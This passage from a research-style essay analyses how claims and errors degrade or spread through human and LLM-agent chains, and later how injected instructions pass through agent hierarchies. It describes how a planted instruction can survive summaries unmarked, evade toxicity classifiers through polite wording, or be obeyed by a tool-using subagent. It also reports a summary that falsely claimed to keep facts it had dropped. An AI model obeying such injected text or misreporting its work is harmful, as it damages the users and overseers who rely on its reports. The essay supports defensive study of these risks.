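Σ p(h|d)p(d) = Σ p(d|h)p(h) = p(h),

summing over all messages d. The first step inserts Bayes' rule, which cancels p(d). The second uses the fact that the probabilities of all the messages a holder of h might send add up to 1. So a chain that has reached the prior stays there. If every hypothesis can eventually lead to every other and the chain doesn't move in a fixed cycle, standard results on such processes guarantee that it approaches the prior from any starting point.

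Suppose everyone gives a planted claim a prior of 0.1, and messages match the sender's belief 80% of the time. Someone who hears the claim asserted then believes it with probability 0.08/(0.08 + 0.18), or about 0.31. Someone who hears it denied believes it with probability 0.03. If the first person is certain of the claim, the second hears it asserted 80% of the time and believes it with probability 0.8 × 0.31 + 0.2 × 0.03, or about 0.25. The probability falls to 0.13 for the third person and 0.10 for the fourth. More reliable messages slow this decline, but belief still falls toward the prior of 0.1. At 95% reliability, the probabilities for the second, third and fourth people are 0.64, 0.43 and 0.30, and it takes about ten hops to reach 0.11.

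A chain weakens claims that go against its members' bias, but it strengthens claims that fit it. Suppose the prior is 0.9, messages are 80% reliable and the first person is equally likely to believe or reject the claim. The probability of belief then rises from 0.5 to 0.83 and then 0.89. This increase depends little on the first person. If they had firmly rejected the claim, the probability would still have risen to 0.75, 0.87 and 0.90. Whether a claim fits the bias or not, each hop keeps only 17% of the remaining difference made by the first person (a gain of 0.17). If an attacker plants a claim that fits the bias, everyone at the end of the chain may believe it, but they would mostly have believed it anyway.

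Griffiths and Kalish, with a colleague, also tested the prediction on 288 undergraduates. Each participant learned how the length of one bar on a screen determined the height of another. They trained on 50 examples and then gave 50 answers without feedback. Those answers became the next participant's training examples. Earlier experiments had shown that people find the rule "longer means taller" easiest to learn. Of the 32 chains, eight started with that rule, eight with its opposite, eight with a U-shaped curve and eight with random pairs.

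Of the 24 chains that started with something other than "longer means taller", 20 converged on that rule, usually within a few of the nine generations. Three converged on the opposite rule and one did not settle. A prior that gives some weight to the opposite rule would explain those three, but so would ending the chains before they had time to move away from it.

### Choosing the most probable hypothesis

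The outcome changes if people always adopt the hypothesis they consider most probable instead of sampling. With a prior of 0.1 and messages that are 80% reliable, hearing the planted claim raises its probability to only 31%, so nobody adopts it and belief falls from 1 to 0 in one hop. At 95% reliability, hearing the claim raises its probability to 68%, so everyone adopts whatever they hear. Belief then falls slowly, to 0.95, 0.91 and 0.86, and drifts towards 0.5 through random errors alone. The same people can therefore block a claim completely or relay it almost perfectly, depending on how reliable they think the messages are.

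Ambiguous messages restore the influence of the receiver's prior beliefs. Suppose half of all messages fit both hypotheses equally well and the other half are 95% reliable. Anyone who receives an ambiguous message adopts the hypothesis they already favoured. By Griffiths and Kalish's formula, the favoured hypothesis then prevails about 95% of the time in the long run, whether its prior is 0.51 or 0.94. If people instead sampled from their posterior, it would prevail 51% or 94% of the time, respectively. *Innateness and culture in the evolution of language* similarly finds that transmission can magnify weak learning biases into strong universal features of language. The loss of detail in Bartlett's chains may therefore strengthen the drift, because receivers rely more on their biases when a message is vaguer.

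### When the premises fail

The convergence proof assumes that everyone has the same prior. If priors differ, the last few people have the most influence. Suppose messages are 80% reliable and people sample from their posteriors. If a long chain of people who give the claim even odds has settled at 0.5, adding one sceptic with a prior of 0.1 to the end lowers belief to 0.17. If the chain instead consists of such sceptics, adding one person who gives the claim even odds to the end raises belief from 0.10 to 0.36.

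The proof also assumes that people know how reliable messages are, but they often can't tell how far a claim has travelled. *It happened to a friend of a friend* covers four studies in which 1,824 participants read a rumour and passed it on. Participants who heard from a friend that "a friend told me" tended to attribute the rumour to just "a friend". This shortening made the rumour seem more plausible and made people more willing to share it. A claim can therefore pass through many people and still seem only one or two steps from a witness. If people adopt the most probable hypothesis, this gain in apparent reliability could be enough to make them relay a claim they would otherwise have blocked.

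In the proof, each person hears only from the previous one and cannot consult the original. If people see the choices of many predecessors, an information cascade can develop. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* reports an experiment in which content survived better when people learned once from each of two demonstrators than when they learned twice from the same one. In models where learners hear from several people, or where their hypotheses include how often events occur in the world, the outcome no longer depends on the prior alone. However, in a later chain experiment on risk messages, showing participants the initial information again did not reduce their bias.

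Senders in the proof are also honest, in that their messages reflect the hypothesis they hold. The students who judged bar heights didn't know that anyone would learn from their answers. In ordinary conversation, people choose what to pass on, and may tell a more exciting version of a story than the one they believe. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry *Iterated Learning* lists biases in reproduction, as well as in learning, among the forces that shape a chain.

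Deliberate deception is harder to contain if it recurs. In the earlier sampling chain, with a prior of 0.1 and messages that are 80% reliable, one liar in the middle who asserts the planted claim raises the next person's belief to 0.31, but after two more hops it is back to 0.11. The same liar does far more damage just before the decision-maker. If one in five people, spread at random along the chain, always asserts the claim, belief among the others settles at 0.15 instead of 0.10. A deceiver who can choose the claim gains more from one that people already consider fairly likely. The same share of liars raises belief from a prior of 0.40 to 0.49.

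## What language models do to messages passed along a chain

Researchers also run transmission chains with language models in place of people. Each model receives a fixed instruction and the previous model's text, and its output becomes the next model's input. Unlike Bartlett's participants, who worked from memory, a model can reread the text while it writes, so forgetting does not explain what it leaves out.

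Early results nevertheless resembled those for people. Acerbi and Stubbersfield reported in 2023 that ChatGPT, given stories from earlier human experiments, favoured much the same content. According to *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, such models share people's preference for negative, social and stereotype-consistent information. Acerbi and Stubbersfield counted only which details of the original survived. *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* also considered what the retellers added, and 1,068 people rated the emotions in the retellings. The emotions stayed stable overall. Both results can hold if retellers keep the negative details and add material that balances them.

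### Everything, or the important parts

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, sent a 195-word news article about library renovations down 100 chains of 100 steps each. At every step, Gemini 3.0 Flash had to share "the important parts" with the next agent. About nine of the article's 26 pieces of information remained at the end, in a text of about 50 words.

*Faithful, Not Corrective* (Zeng, 2026) found almost no loss of facts over six hops. Each brief contained twelve facts, such as names, deadlines and prohibitions, and each agent had to reissue the complete brief. With DeepSeek-v4-flash as the relay, between 97.3% and 100% of the facts survived all six hops, depending on the message format. Making each agent analyse the brief before passing it on changed the result by less than two percentage points.

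These two studies differ in model, text and chain length as well as in their instructions to the agents. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) describes a test that changed only the instructions. The test repeated an earlier experiment in which 15 agents in a row were told to pass on a message "as accurately as possible". Without that phrase, the message's meaning, measured by a similarity score, drifted from the original significantly faster. Chains told to be as inaccurate as possible did not differ significantly from chains given no instruction about accuracy (p = 0.079), but the estimate of the difference was too imprecise to show that the two are equivalent.

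*The PIMMUR Principles* treats the instruction to be accurate as a flaw, because an experiment that includes it measures obedience rather than how gossip naturally decays. The same result is useful to someone designing a hierarchy, because a phrase in the brief can raise the rate at which content survives the chain, though it may do so for false content as well as true.

Instructions can't make up for a weak model. When Zeng gave the same task to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model from 2024, only 61% to 82% of the facts survived six hops. The format now mattered a great deal. The model lost up to 20% of the facts at the first hop when it converted the brief into JSON, a format with labelled fields, but only another five percentage points over the next five hops. With free prose, it lost 22 points over those same five hops.

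Zeng also planted an error in the small model's chains. After the third hop, he copied each chain and, in the copy, replaced the name of the person responsible for the task with a wrong one. Three hops later, the wrong name was still there in 83% to 100% of the copies, depending on the format. The correct name survived in 86% to 100% of the unaltered chains. Even the 83% figure amounts to a survival rate of 94% per hop. However, the agents could not detect the error, because nothing else in the brief contradicted the wrong name, and their instructions did not ask them to look for errors. The error did no measurable damage to the other eleven facts.

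### Which details last

In the library chains, almost all the loss came in the first 20 steps. If every piece of information were equally likely to survive each step, a fall from 26 pieces to nine in 20 steps would imply a survival rate of about 0.95 per step, and almost nothing would be left after 100 steps.

One reason for the plateau is that some details last far longer than others. The city's name survived in every chain. Half-lives were more than 100 steps for sums of money and quantities, 7 to 57 steps for names of people, dates and the council's vote, and only one to three steps for percentages, quotations, claims and hedges. A councilman's warning that costs were "likely to increase" could therefore lose its hedge or disappear, while the $4.7 million budget stayed in the text.

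Another possible reason is that details compete for space, and a short text has fewer details left to compete. Ghafouri and Ferrara tested for competition by sending political arguments down chains, either alone or in groups of four. In the groups, arguments that people tend to find persuasive kept 25% of their content, and weaker ones kept 14%. Grouping lowered the share kept by 15 percentage points for the weaker arguments and by three for the stronger ones. With only eight arguments in total, this difference was not statistically significant, but it fits the idea that crowding does less harm to text that an attacker wrote to stand out. Whether an argument was for or against the proposal made almost no difference.

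### Facts that change

The library article mostly lost facts without acquiring false ones, but translation chains also alter facts. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025), models translated English texts into another language and back 100 times. In one original news item, a lorry driver was fined after his load of slabs wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. In the output after 100 rounds through Thai with Llama 3.1 8B, a small car had received $50,000 in compensation for a collision with a rock that caused an explosion.

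The researchers used 150 texts from each of three collections, and another model checked the statements in each translation against the original. On news articles, Llama lost facts about 4.5 times as fast through Thai as through French, and Mistral 7B about 5.4 times as fast, probably because the models had seen much less Thai in training. When each round went through both languages and used a random mix of the two models, the factual score fell to 0.06 out of 1 after ten rounds and 0.04 after 100. Here too, a constant survival rate fitted to the first ten rounds would be badly wrong, because it would predict almost no facts after 30.

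Mixing models did not reliably filter out errors. In translation through Thai, the mix did better than Mistral alone but worse than Llama alone, so adding a weaker model to a chain of stronger ones worsened the results. In a smaller test that repeatedly rephrased 30 articles, a mix of three models lost more than any of them did alone.

Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how freely a model departs from its most probable next word, reduced the loss of facts. With the temperature near zero, Llama's French chains lost a few facts in the first two rounds and then stabilised, perhaps because they had reached a text that the model's own translations reproduce. At a temperature of 1, the losses continued. A prompt that explicitly forbade adding, omitting or changing details also preserved more facts. Both tests used only 30 articles and one model.

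All the models in these translation chains had between seven and nine billion parameters, and much better models have since replaced them. Zeng's results with DeepSeek suggest that newer models relay facts far more faithfully, but he did not test translation or chains longer than six hops.

### Measuring attractors

An attractor is easiest to see when texts that start far apart end up alike. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, looked for this in chains of 50 steps. They started five chains from each of 20 texts and told six models to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. At each step they measured the text's toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length. For each property, they then fitted a straight line that predicts the final value from the initial one:

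final = a + m × initial.

The slope m is the gain of the whole chain, meaning the share of an initial difference that remains at the end. If m is between −1 and 1, repeating the process moves values toward a/(1 − m), the attractor's position. The attractor's strength is 1 − m. For example, with a = 4 and m = 0.2, texts that start at 0 and 10 end at 4 and 6, and repeating the process would bring both closer to 5.

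Attractors were strongest when models continued the text and weakest when they rephrased it, so looser instructions gave the models' own tendencies more influence. Toxicity had the strongest attractors, and toxic texts quickly became harmless. The attractors' positions varied between models. For instance, GPT-3.5 tended to shorten texts, while GPT-4o-mini lengthened them.

A test of a single step could rank models wrongly. When asked to take inspiration from a text, Mistral 7B produced less toxic output than Llama 3 8B after one step, but more toxic output after nine. The straight-line method can find only one attractor per property, but in some Llama 3 chains, positivity settled around two different values.

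It is unclear where current models' attractors for toxicity or length lie, because newer models have replaced all six that Perez and colleagues tested, and later studies mostly track other properties. However, Ghafouri and Ferrara found an attractor for certainty in Gemini 3.0 Flash. They wrote ten versions of a text on artificial sweeteners, ranging from very tentative to absolutely certain. On a certainty scale from 0 to 10, the versions started between 2.4 and 7.2, and after 100 steps all were near 4.4. Only 8% of the initial gap between the more tentative half and the more assertive half remained. A false claim would therefore end up sounding moderately certain even if it began as a guess, and an attacker would gain little by stating it in absolute terms.

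A text that presented three views on data privacy also lost most of them. Its final versions contained an average of 0.9 of the three views, and only 59% still acknowledged trade-offs. The count of views relied on keywords, so it may have missed some views that were reworded.

### The last step, to a human reader

After 100 steps between agents, Ghafouri and Ferrara instructed the model to share the text with a human reader instead. This last step did not change the number of facts in the library article, but it did change the tone of emotional texts. A post by someone anxious about a new job still read as anxious in 96% of chains before the last step but in only 27% after it, and most of the other versions sounded hopeful. An angry post still read as angry in 94% of chains before the last step and 59% after it. Survival rates measured between agents may therefore not hold for the root agent's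 final answer.

About 200 people per type of text then read either the original or the final version for human readers. Those who read the original library article answered 81% of factual questions correctly, compared with 42% for the final version. Most readers of the final version knew the size of the investment, but only 1% could identify the councilman who had opposed it. But readers rated the final versions of the sweetener texts more credible than the originals, at 4.4 versus 3.8 on a seven-point scale when the original was tentative and 4.3 versus 3.4 when it was assertive.

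Ghafouri and Ferrara conclude that such chains make text seem more authoritative while removing its substance, but the loss of facts and the gain in credibility came from different texts. Readers of the shortened library article rated it as less informative, and readers of the privacy text noticed that it presented several views less fairly. The sweetener originals also had deliberately extreme tones, so any move towards the middle could have made them more believable. The experiment does not show that people trust an ordinary article more after it has lost most of its facts.

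### Summaries of summaries

In all the chains above, the first agent was given the facts. Subagents often have to work something out, and may have to hand over their work unfinished. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) tested such handovers with 56 small text games whose rules the players had to discover. It compared eight agents, who each played one round and left the next agent a note of at most 300 characters, with a single agent who played all eight rounds and remembered everything. Each game's rules fitted into 300 characters, and models that received them in advance nearly always did well.

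All six models, including GPT-6 Astra, learned less as a chain than as a single agent. For four of them, the eighth agent in the chain did about as well as the single agent did in its fourth round. For the other two, the eighth agent only matched the single agent's second or third round.

Liu also checked the notes rule by rule. With GPT-6.1 Sol, a rule that one note stated correctly was still correct in the next 89% of the time. A missing rule appeared in the next note 14% of the time, because each agent could learn something from its own round. If wrong statements, which were rare, count as missing, these two rates balance when about 56% of the rules are correct:

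0.14 / (0.14 + 0.11) = 0.56.

The actual share levelled off at 50%. So a chain can keep half its content indefinitely even if every hop loses 11% of it, as long as agents can access the source themselves. An agent that only merges other agents' reports doesn't have that access.

The 300-character limit on notes caused only part of the loss. In another version, each writer had the same limit but could read the full record of all earlier rounds. On the ten games where each model lost the most, this recovered 82% of the loss for GPT-6 Astra and 70% for GPT-6.1 Sol. Choosing the worst games probably exaggerates the benefit, but GPT-6.1 Sol still recovered about 60% across all 56 games, so most of its loss came from summarizing earlier summaries. The weaker GPT-5.6 Terra recovered only 40%, even on its ten worst games.

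Liu asked GPT-6.1 Sol to revise the previous note instead of writing a new one, or to list what it had confirmed, ruled out and left open. Both instructions helped little, and far less than the full record did. An instruction to be accurate can preserve facts that are recognisable as facts when the note is written, but not clues that only make sense in combination with later evidence.

### Ten facts and 138 summaries

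When a long conversation no longer fits in a coding agent's context, the agent writes a summary and continues from that. This happens within one agent, so the delegation depth is zero, but the task resembles writing a report for another agent. In *Delivery, Not Storage*, Saha (2026) tracked ten invented facts, such as a rollback deadline, while Claude Haiku 4.5 audited 64 code files. The facts appeared once, in a file that Saha then deleted.

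In the first run, 106 of the agent's 108 summaries, including the first, contained none of the facts. The other two came after a search by the agent happened to bring the facts back into the conversation.

In the second run, Saha's software put all ten facts back into the conversation after every summary, so each new summary tested whether the facts passed through a single hop. The first three summaries left out all ten facts, 53 of the next 63 included all ten, and the last 72 included none. Every summary in both runs contained either all ten facts or none.

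These results don't fit a constant survival rate. In the second run, the average rate was 38%. If each fact had survived independently at that rate, a typical summary would have contained about four of the ten, and fewer than one in a hundred would have contained all or none. Even if the model kept or dropped all ten facts together, a constant rate of 38% would produce 72 omissions in a row less than once in a trillion runs. A researcher's estimate would also have depended on which summaries they tested, since the survival rate was 84% in the middle stretch and zero in the last 72 summaries.

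Saha cannot fully explain the change. He suspects that the agent's growing audit report, or its increasing confusion about the task, affected what it kept. The agent had begun to refer to phases that didn't exist, such as "Phase 52" in a sixteen-phase audit, and its summaries passed this error on. In a pilot run, a summary stated that it had kept all ten facts when it contained none.

Saha did only one full run of each kind, with a small model, and was testing memory software he had built. Larger models may well summarise more consistently. The facts also had nothing to do with the audit, so leaving them out was defensible. Still, the second run shows that whether a fact survives can depend as much on the agent's state as on the content. The formula s^d then fails even for a single, fixed text, because s can change while the system is running.

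### Text that gives orders

The texts in these chains were descriptions or opinions, not attempts to take control of the agents that read them. They are fairly direct evidence about what happens to a planted false claim. The wrong name in Zeng's study shows that a relay told to pass on everything will also pass on a plausible error. If agents are told to select the important parts, a false sum of money will probably outlast a false quotation.

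An injected instruction differs from neutral text because it can change how an agent processes what it reads. In a neutral chain, the agents' instructions stay the same at every step and only the text varies. If an agent obeys an injected instruction, that instruction affects what the agent writes next, including whether it repeats the instruction. An injected instruction could therefore survive more often than any neutral sentence. It could also survive less often, since developers train models to ignore such instructions but have no reason to train them to ignore neutral content.

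These studies also measure whether wording or meaning survives, not whether agents follow planted instructions. If a subagent reports a planted instruction but ignores it, a count of surviving facts includes the instruction even though the attack failed. When two subagents in the benchmark by Mao and colleagues deleted a file, the same count would have missed the attack because the final answer contained no trace of it.

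The strong attractor for toxicity also offers little protection, because the classifier that Perez and colleagues used looks for rude or disrespectful language, and an attacker can word a malicious instruction politely. The rapid loss of quotations is more worrying, because quotation marks can show that a sentence came from a web page and not from the agent that wrote the report. A planted instruction that survives several summaries may reach the next agent without any sign that an outsider wrote it.

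## Errors passing through layers of agents

Besides relaying text, agents in a working system research, write code and review one another's output, so each can correct an error it receives or build on it. Two studies from 2026 measured which of these happens and got opposite results. False content faded as it passed from agent to agent in one study, but in the other a single false claim came to dominate nearly every system the researchers tested.

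### Three agents improving one answer

In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten general topics, such as photosynthesis, vaccines and the Roman Empire. The first agent answered a prompt, and each later agent received the prompt and all earlier answers and wrote an updated answer.

The researchers split every answer into single claims and gave each claim a hallucination score from 0 to 1, based partly on its similarity to a list of reference facts and partly on another model's verdict. In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the third, a ratio of 0.64. In the two-agent chains, the ratio was 0.84. Factual accuracy, a separate measure, fell from 0.789 to 0.769 over three agents.

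Jamshidi and colleagues also matched each claim with its closest counterpart in the next answer. The second agent corrected 32% of the claims and deleted 11%, while 25% stayed false and 9% got worse. Most of the rest survived in a weaker form. The third agent corrected 39% and left 18% unchanged. If the third agent's treatment of a claim doesn't depend on the second's, 8% of false claims would get past both agents at full strength or worse, or about 25% counting weakened and altered versions. So a false claim had a real chance of reaching the final answer even in chains that improved on average.

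### The model or its position

The published averages imply that GPT-5.3 always went first in these runs, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B third. To six decimal places, GPT-5.3's average score equals the average for first agents, and LLaMA's equals the average for third agents. The fall in scores from first to third agent could therefore mean that later agents fix errors, or only that LLaMA's answers score lower in any position.

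A further test ran the three models in all six possible orders. The average final score was 0.267 for chains that ended with LLaMA and 0.332 for chains that ended with GPT-5.3. GPT-5.3 had scored 0.418 when it went first, so it did better at the end of a chain than at the start. The score fell by 0.151 between GPT-5.3 at the start and LLaMA at the end. Position seems to account for 0.086 of that improvement, a little over half, and the change of model for the rest. This split is rough because it combines two sets of runs.

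Most of the loss of accuracy in the main runs probably came from having LLaMA write last, since GPT-5.3's accuracy was 0.792 at the start of a chain and 0.790 at the end. Jamshidi and colleagues instead attribute the loss to repeated refinement.

### A lower score without more truth

Adding agents didn't raise accuracy in any of these comparisons, so the falling score may not reflect fewer errors. A claim with no close match in the reference list counts as unsupported, even if it is true. Answers about climate change and machine learning were equally accurate (0.82) but scored 0.394 and 0.302, respectively. An agent could lower the score by removing true details that aren't on the list, without correcting anything.

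The score also depends heavily on the scoring method. When the researchers left out the step that splits answers into claims, the final score rose from 0.272 to 0.338. The agents never saw their scores, so only the measurement changed, but the difference was almost half as large as the whole improvement over three agents. A single agent that could look things up scored higher than the chain, at 0.33 to 0.35, but was also the most accurate, at 0.80 to 0.82.

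Jamshidi and colleagues describe chains of five and seven agents, and chains with planted errors, but report no results for either. Their results therefore cover only models' own mistakes over at most two hops.

### One false notice in six frameworks

Xie and colleagues planted an error in teams of three or four agents, which they built with six frameworks, or software toolkits for building such teams. The error was a plausible but outdated notice in the first agent's standing instructions, saying that a data source had moved. They then counted the agents that repeated the notice or relied on it, excluding any that explicitly rejected it.

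Every agent adopted the notice in five of the six frameworks, and 89% did in the sixth, LangChain. Some teams had a reviewer or quality-assurance role, but this did not stop the notice from spreading.

How far the notice spread depended heavily on where it started. Two of the frameworks, LangGraph and CrewAI, have a hub that directs the other agents and collects their work, much like a root agent. In both, a notice in the hub's instructions reached the whole team. When the notice was in a worker's instructions instead, average adoption was only 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI. One worker is a quarter of a team of four, so if the count includes the worker given the notice, these rates suggest that the notice often failed to appear even in that worker's own output. The rates don't show how often the hub accepted the notice when a worker did pass it on.

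In a second experiment, the researchers inserted a false claim into an ordinary message and checked whether it reached the team's final product. In some runs they stated the claim plainly, and in others they presented it as company policy or as an urgent security fix. In LangChain, a chain of four agents, the plain version reached the final product in about 1% of runs and the two framed versions in 96%. The agents and the number of hops were the same, so the wording alone made the difference. The agents may have ignored the plain claim because it seemed irrelevant, rather than because they recognised it as false.

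The other frameworks showed the same contrast, with two exceptions. In MetaGPT, the plain claim succeeded in 47% of runs on mathematical tasks, compared with 5% and 12% on the other two kinds of task. In CrewAI, the framed claims succeeded in only 42% of runs, although they succeeded almost every time in LangGraph, which also has a hub. How often a claim succeeds therefore depends on much besides the system's layout.

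Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to correct with time. When they intervened at the second, fourth and sixth steps, the agents had already produced 1.0, 2.9 and 3.9 rounds of work based on the error. These figures show how much work a late correction has to undo. But they cover only what happened before the intervention, so they would rise even if late corrections worked as well as early ones.

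### Why the results differ

The results differ partly because the studies scored answers differently. Jamshidi and colleagues averaged over all the claims in an answer, which can fall even if the one claim an attacker cares about survives. Xie and colleagues followed a single claim.

Scoring can't fully explain the gap, though, because the two studies' results also differ when both follow single claims. Between a third and a half of the false claims in Jamshidi's chains survived the first hop, depending on whether weakened claims count. Xie and colleagues fitted their spread model to the framed claims and estimated a 98.5% chance that a claim would pass one hop in LangChain. Across the six frameworks, they estimated at most a 2% chance per round that an agent would drop a framed claim it already held.

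Another possible explanation is that Jamshidi's agents could all see the original prompt. But in two of Xie's frameworks, AutoGen and CAMEL, every agent read the whole shared conversation, and the notice still reached all of them. Context helps only if it bears on the claim, and agents can't use a task that names a data source to refute a later notice that the source has moved.

The main difference is probably whether an agent could check the claim. Any large model's training data covers photosynthesis, so a later agent can check a claim about it against what the model learned in training. But an agent can't use its training to check whether a particular company has moved its data. In the terms used earlier for relays, only the agents in the photosynthesis study had a second route to the truth. Kim and colleagues provide some independent support. In their systems where agents checked one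 another's work, factual errors were 22.7% less common on average than with a single agent, and 31.4% less common on financial tasks, where figures are easy to verify.

The agents in the two studies also had different jobs. Jamshidi's agents wrote improved versions of one answer, while many of Xie's built on earlier work, as when an engineer writes code for an architect's design. An engineer has little reason to question the design's assumptions. Neither study varied the job while holding the claim fixed, so the job's effect is uncertain. Xie and colleagues also tested a defence in which each agent reviewed and revised its own output before sending it. Against framed claims, this kept the final product clean in only about 6% of runs. Self-review evidently does little if agents have nothing to compare their work with.

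### A layer that checks single claims

Xie and colleagues then added a layer of software that reads each message before delivery, splits it into individual claims and compares them with a record of claims already confirmed. Claims that the record supports go through. If a claim contradicts the record, the software returns the message to its sender with the evidence and a request to rewrite it.

The layer treats all other claims as uncertain and has three modes for handling them. The lightest passes them on with a warning label and keeps them out of the confirmed record. The middle mode also verifies uncertain claims that come from hubs, and the strictest verifies all uncertain claims.

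The researchers tested the defence layer on three of the frameworks. Against framed claims, the final product stayed clean in 86% of runs in the lightest mode, 90% in the middle mode and 93% in the strictest. In a separate test without any defence, 2% of runs stayed clean. The weakest result was in LangGraph, where the lightest mode stopped only 58% of the claims presented as company policy.

Counting only clean results would overstate how well two rival defences worked. One screened whole messages for unsafe content, and the other restricted which agent could act next. Each kept the final product clean in roughly 70% of runs with framed claims, but mostly by breaking the workflow. Only 1% to 2% of those runs ended with a product that was both clean and usable, compared with 84% for the lightest mode of the claim-checking layer.

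Identifying a false claim achieves almost nothing if the message still goes through. When the layer lacked the step that blocks a message or sends it back, only 3% of runs stayed clean, although the system still did the detection work and used more tokens than with any other part removed. Removing detection instead left 14% of runs clean, and removing the step that splits messages into claims left 40%.

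This protection uses a lot of tokens, from about 21,000 for each clean and usable result in the lightest mode to about 58,000 in the strictest. Checking only the hubs' uncertain claims used 31,000 and protected nearly as well as checking every agent's. The results also depend on what the layer can look up. The researchers built the knowledge base for verification themselves, so the layer's performance on claims outside such a collection is unknown. They also didn't test attackers who adapt to the defence.

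### The factor of seventeen

Kim and colleagues' error amplification factors, 17.2 for agents that work independently and 4.4 for agents under a central coordinator, are often cited as evidence that errors multiply among agents. The paper's original version, from December 2025, described the factor as a relative failure probability. That can't be right, because single agents failed on 53.4% of tasks, so even a system that failed every time would have a ratio of only 1.9.

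The 2026 revision specifies that both are trace-level factors, which measure extra work during a run rather than failed tasks. The table lists them beside the average failure rates.

| Design | Tasks failed | Failures relative to a single agent | Trace-level factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 53.4% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent agents, with answers combined at the end | 63.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
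| Debate among equals | 52.3% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Central coordinator | 53.7% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Coordinator plus direct exchange between agents | 54.8% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

The third column simply divides the average failure rates, and its values are slightly lower than the paper's own task-level factors.

A high trace-level factor does not necessarily mean a worse result. Debating agents had a factor of 7.8 but failed slightly less often than single agents. The highest factor, 17.2, came from the only design in which agents never read one another's work, and each agent's errors went unchecked into the combined answer. That figure is therefore evidence about missing checks, and is only weak evidence about errors that pass from one agent to the next.

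Kim and colleagues also tested whether the factor predicts performance. Their regression covered 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark, and included coordination overhead, the number of tools and the success rate of a single agent. The trace-level factor had no significant effect on its own (p = 0.66) or in combination with the number of tools (p = 0.33). A higher factor was associated with worse results on tasks that single agents already handled well (p = 0.022), but this association is not significant after the paper's correction for testing many predictors at once.

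This null result is also weak evidence. The researchers used one value of the factor for each design across all benchmarks, so the regression had only five distinct values. Other features of the designs, such as their overhead, are also constant across benchmarks, so a regression can hardly separate their effects from the factor's.

The paper's counts of factual errors are more informative. They fell by 22.7% in designs with a coordinator or debate and rose by 4.6% among independent agents. A coordinator was especially good at catching omissions, where an agent forgets something established earlier. Omissions occurred in 8.3% of cases with a coordinator, compared with 16% to 25% for single agents. But when agents under a coordinator could also message each other directly, numerical errors rose above the single-agent level, and misunderstandings between agents rose from 1.8% with a coordinator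 alone to 12.4%.

### When an added layer corrects

A layer lowers the error rate if it corrects more false claims than it spoils true ones. Let x be the share of claims that are false when they reach the layer, c the share of those that the layer corrects, and a the share of true claims that it turns into false ones. The share of false claims afterwards is

x(1 − c) + (1 − x)a,

which is lower than x exactly when xc is greater than (1 − x)a.

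A layer that reduces errors when many incoming claims are false can add errors when few are. If 20 of 100 claims are false and a layer corrects 35% of them, close to the average in Jamshidi's chains, it corrects seven. To reduce errors overall, it must corrupt fewer than seven of the 80 true claims, or about 9%. If only two of 100 claims are false, that limit falls to about 0.7% of the true claims.

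Repeating such a layer moves the share of false claims towards a/(a + c), which is about 10% when a = 0.04 and c = 0.35. If 20% of the claims are false at the start, the share falls to 16% after one layer and 14% after two. If 2% are false at the start, it rises to 5% and then 7%. These figures assume that each layer is as likely as the last to catch the remaining errors, but errors that one agent misses are probably harder for the next to catch.

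Results from Kim and colleagues fit this pattern. Extra agents tended to stop helping once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. The statistical evidence for this relationship is much weaker when the analysis accounts for similarities between results from the same benchmark (p rises from 0.004 to 0.105). However, the threshold gave the right prediction for 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark on two further benchmarks.

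The correction rate c depends mainly on whether the layer has evidence that the layer below did not supply. That evidence can be knowledge from training, the original source or a trusted record, such as the one in Xie's claim-checking layer. In the council's question about buses, an agent with knowledge of how batteries behave in the cold may well flag an implausible range figure. It would probably accept a false statement that the operator had changed its test procedure, because it has no evidence to check that statement against.

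The rate of new errors, a, depends more on how the task divides. In financial analysis, which splits into parts that agents can complete separately, a system with a coordinator had an 81% higher success rate than a single agent. In a crafting game where every action changes what is possible next, all the multi-agent designs did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Every system had the same total token budget, so agents that used tokens on messages had fewer left for planning, and some of the loss came from this rather than from errors passing between agents.

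A capable agent at the top does not fully make up for weak ones below. On web research tasks, Kim and colleagues paired a stronger and a weaker model from each of three developers. For all three, teams did better with the stronger model as subagents than as coordinator, by two to five percentage points. These margins are small for 100 tasks, but they are consistent with the limit on relays, since a coordinator can't recover information its subagents didn't find or didn't report.

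The effect of adding a layer also depends on where the mistake starts. When a worker is mistaken, a layer above it provides another chance to catch the mistake, as the low adoption of worker-planted notices suggests. When the root agent is mistaken, a layer below it mostly adds agents that act on the mistake, because they receive the false claim as part of their instructions.

None of the three studies tested subagents that start their own subagents. The third agent in Jamshidi's chains could read the prompt and both earlier answers in full, whereas a root agent two levels above the work reads only the last summary. The root agent is therefore likely to have a lower correction rate than the 39% Jamshidi's third agents achieved, unless it opens some of the sources itself.

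## Injected goals passing through layers

An injected goal works only if an agent acts on it, whereas a false claim need only be believed. The main reason to hope that layers filter out injected goals is that agents summarise what they pass up. A summariser keeps what serves its task, so it drops a planted instruction, such as an order to forward someone's files, and the agents above never see it.

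This does happen to text that looks irrelevant. In Saha's first run, the summaries almost always left out facts unrelated to the audit, and Xie's four-agent chain dropped nearly every plainly worded false claim. But the argument depends on two unsafe assumptions: that an agent only summarises a text, and that planted text looks different from useful text.

### Acting before summarising

A subagent that reads a poisoned page usually also has tools. If it follows the page's instructions, it does the harm before it writes its report, so a summary cannot undo it. The deleted file in the benchmark by Mao and colleagues is an example.

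Current models seldom obey planted instructions, but a hierarchy reads a lot of text. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% for robustness against direct injections and 97.13% against indirect ones, using figures OpenAI published in October 2026. If the second score means that each planted text has an independent 2.87% chance of success, 24 such texts give an attacker an even chance that at least one subagent obeys.

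### Position within one agent's run

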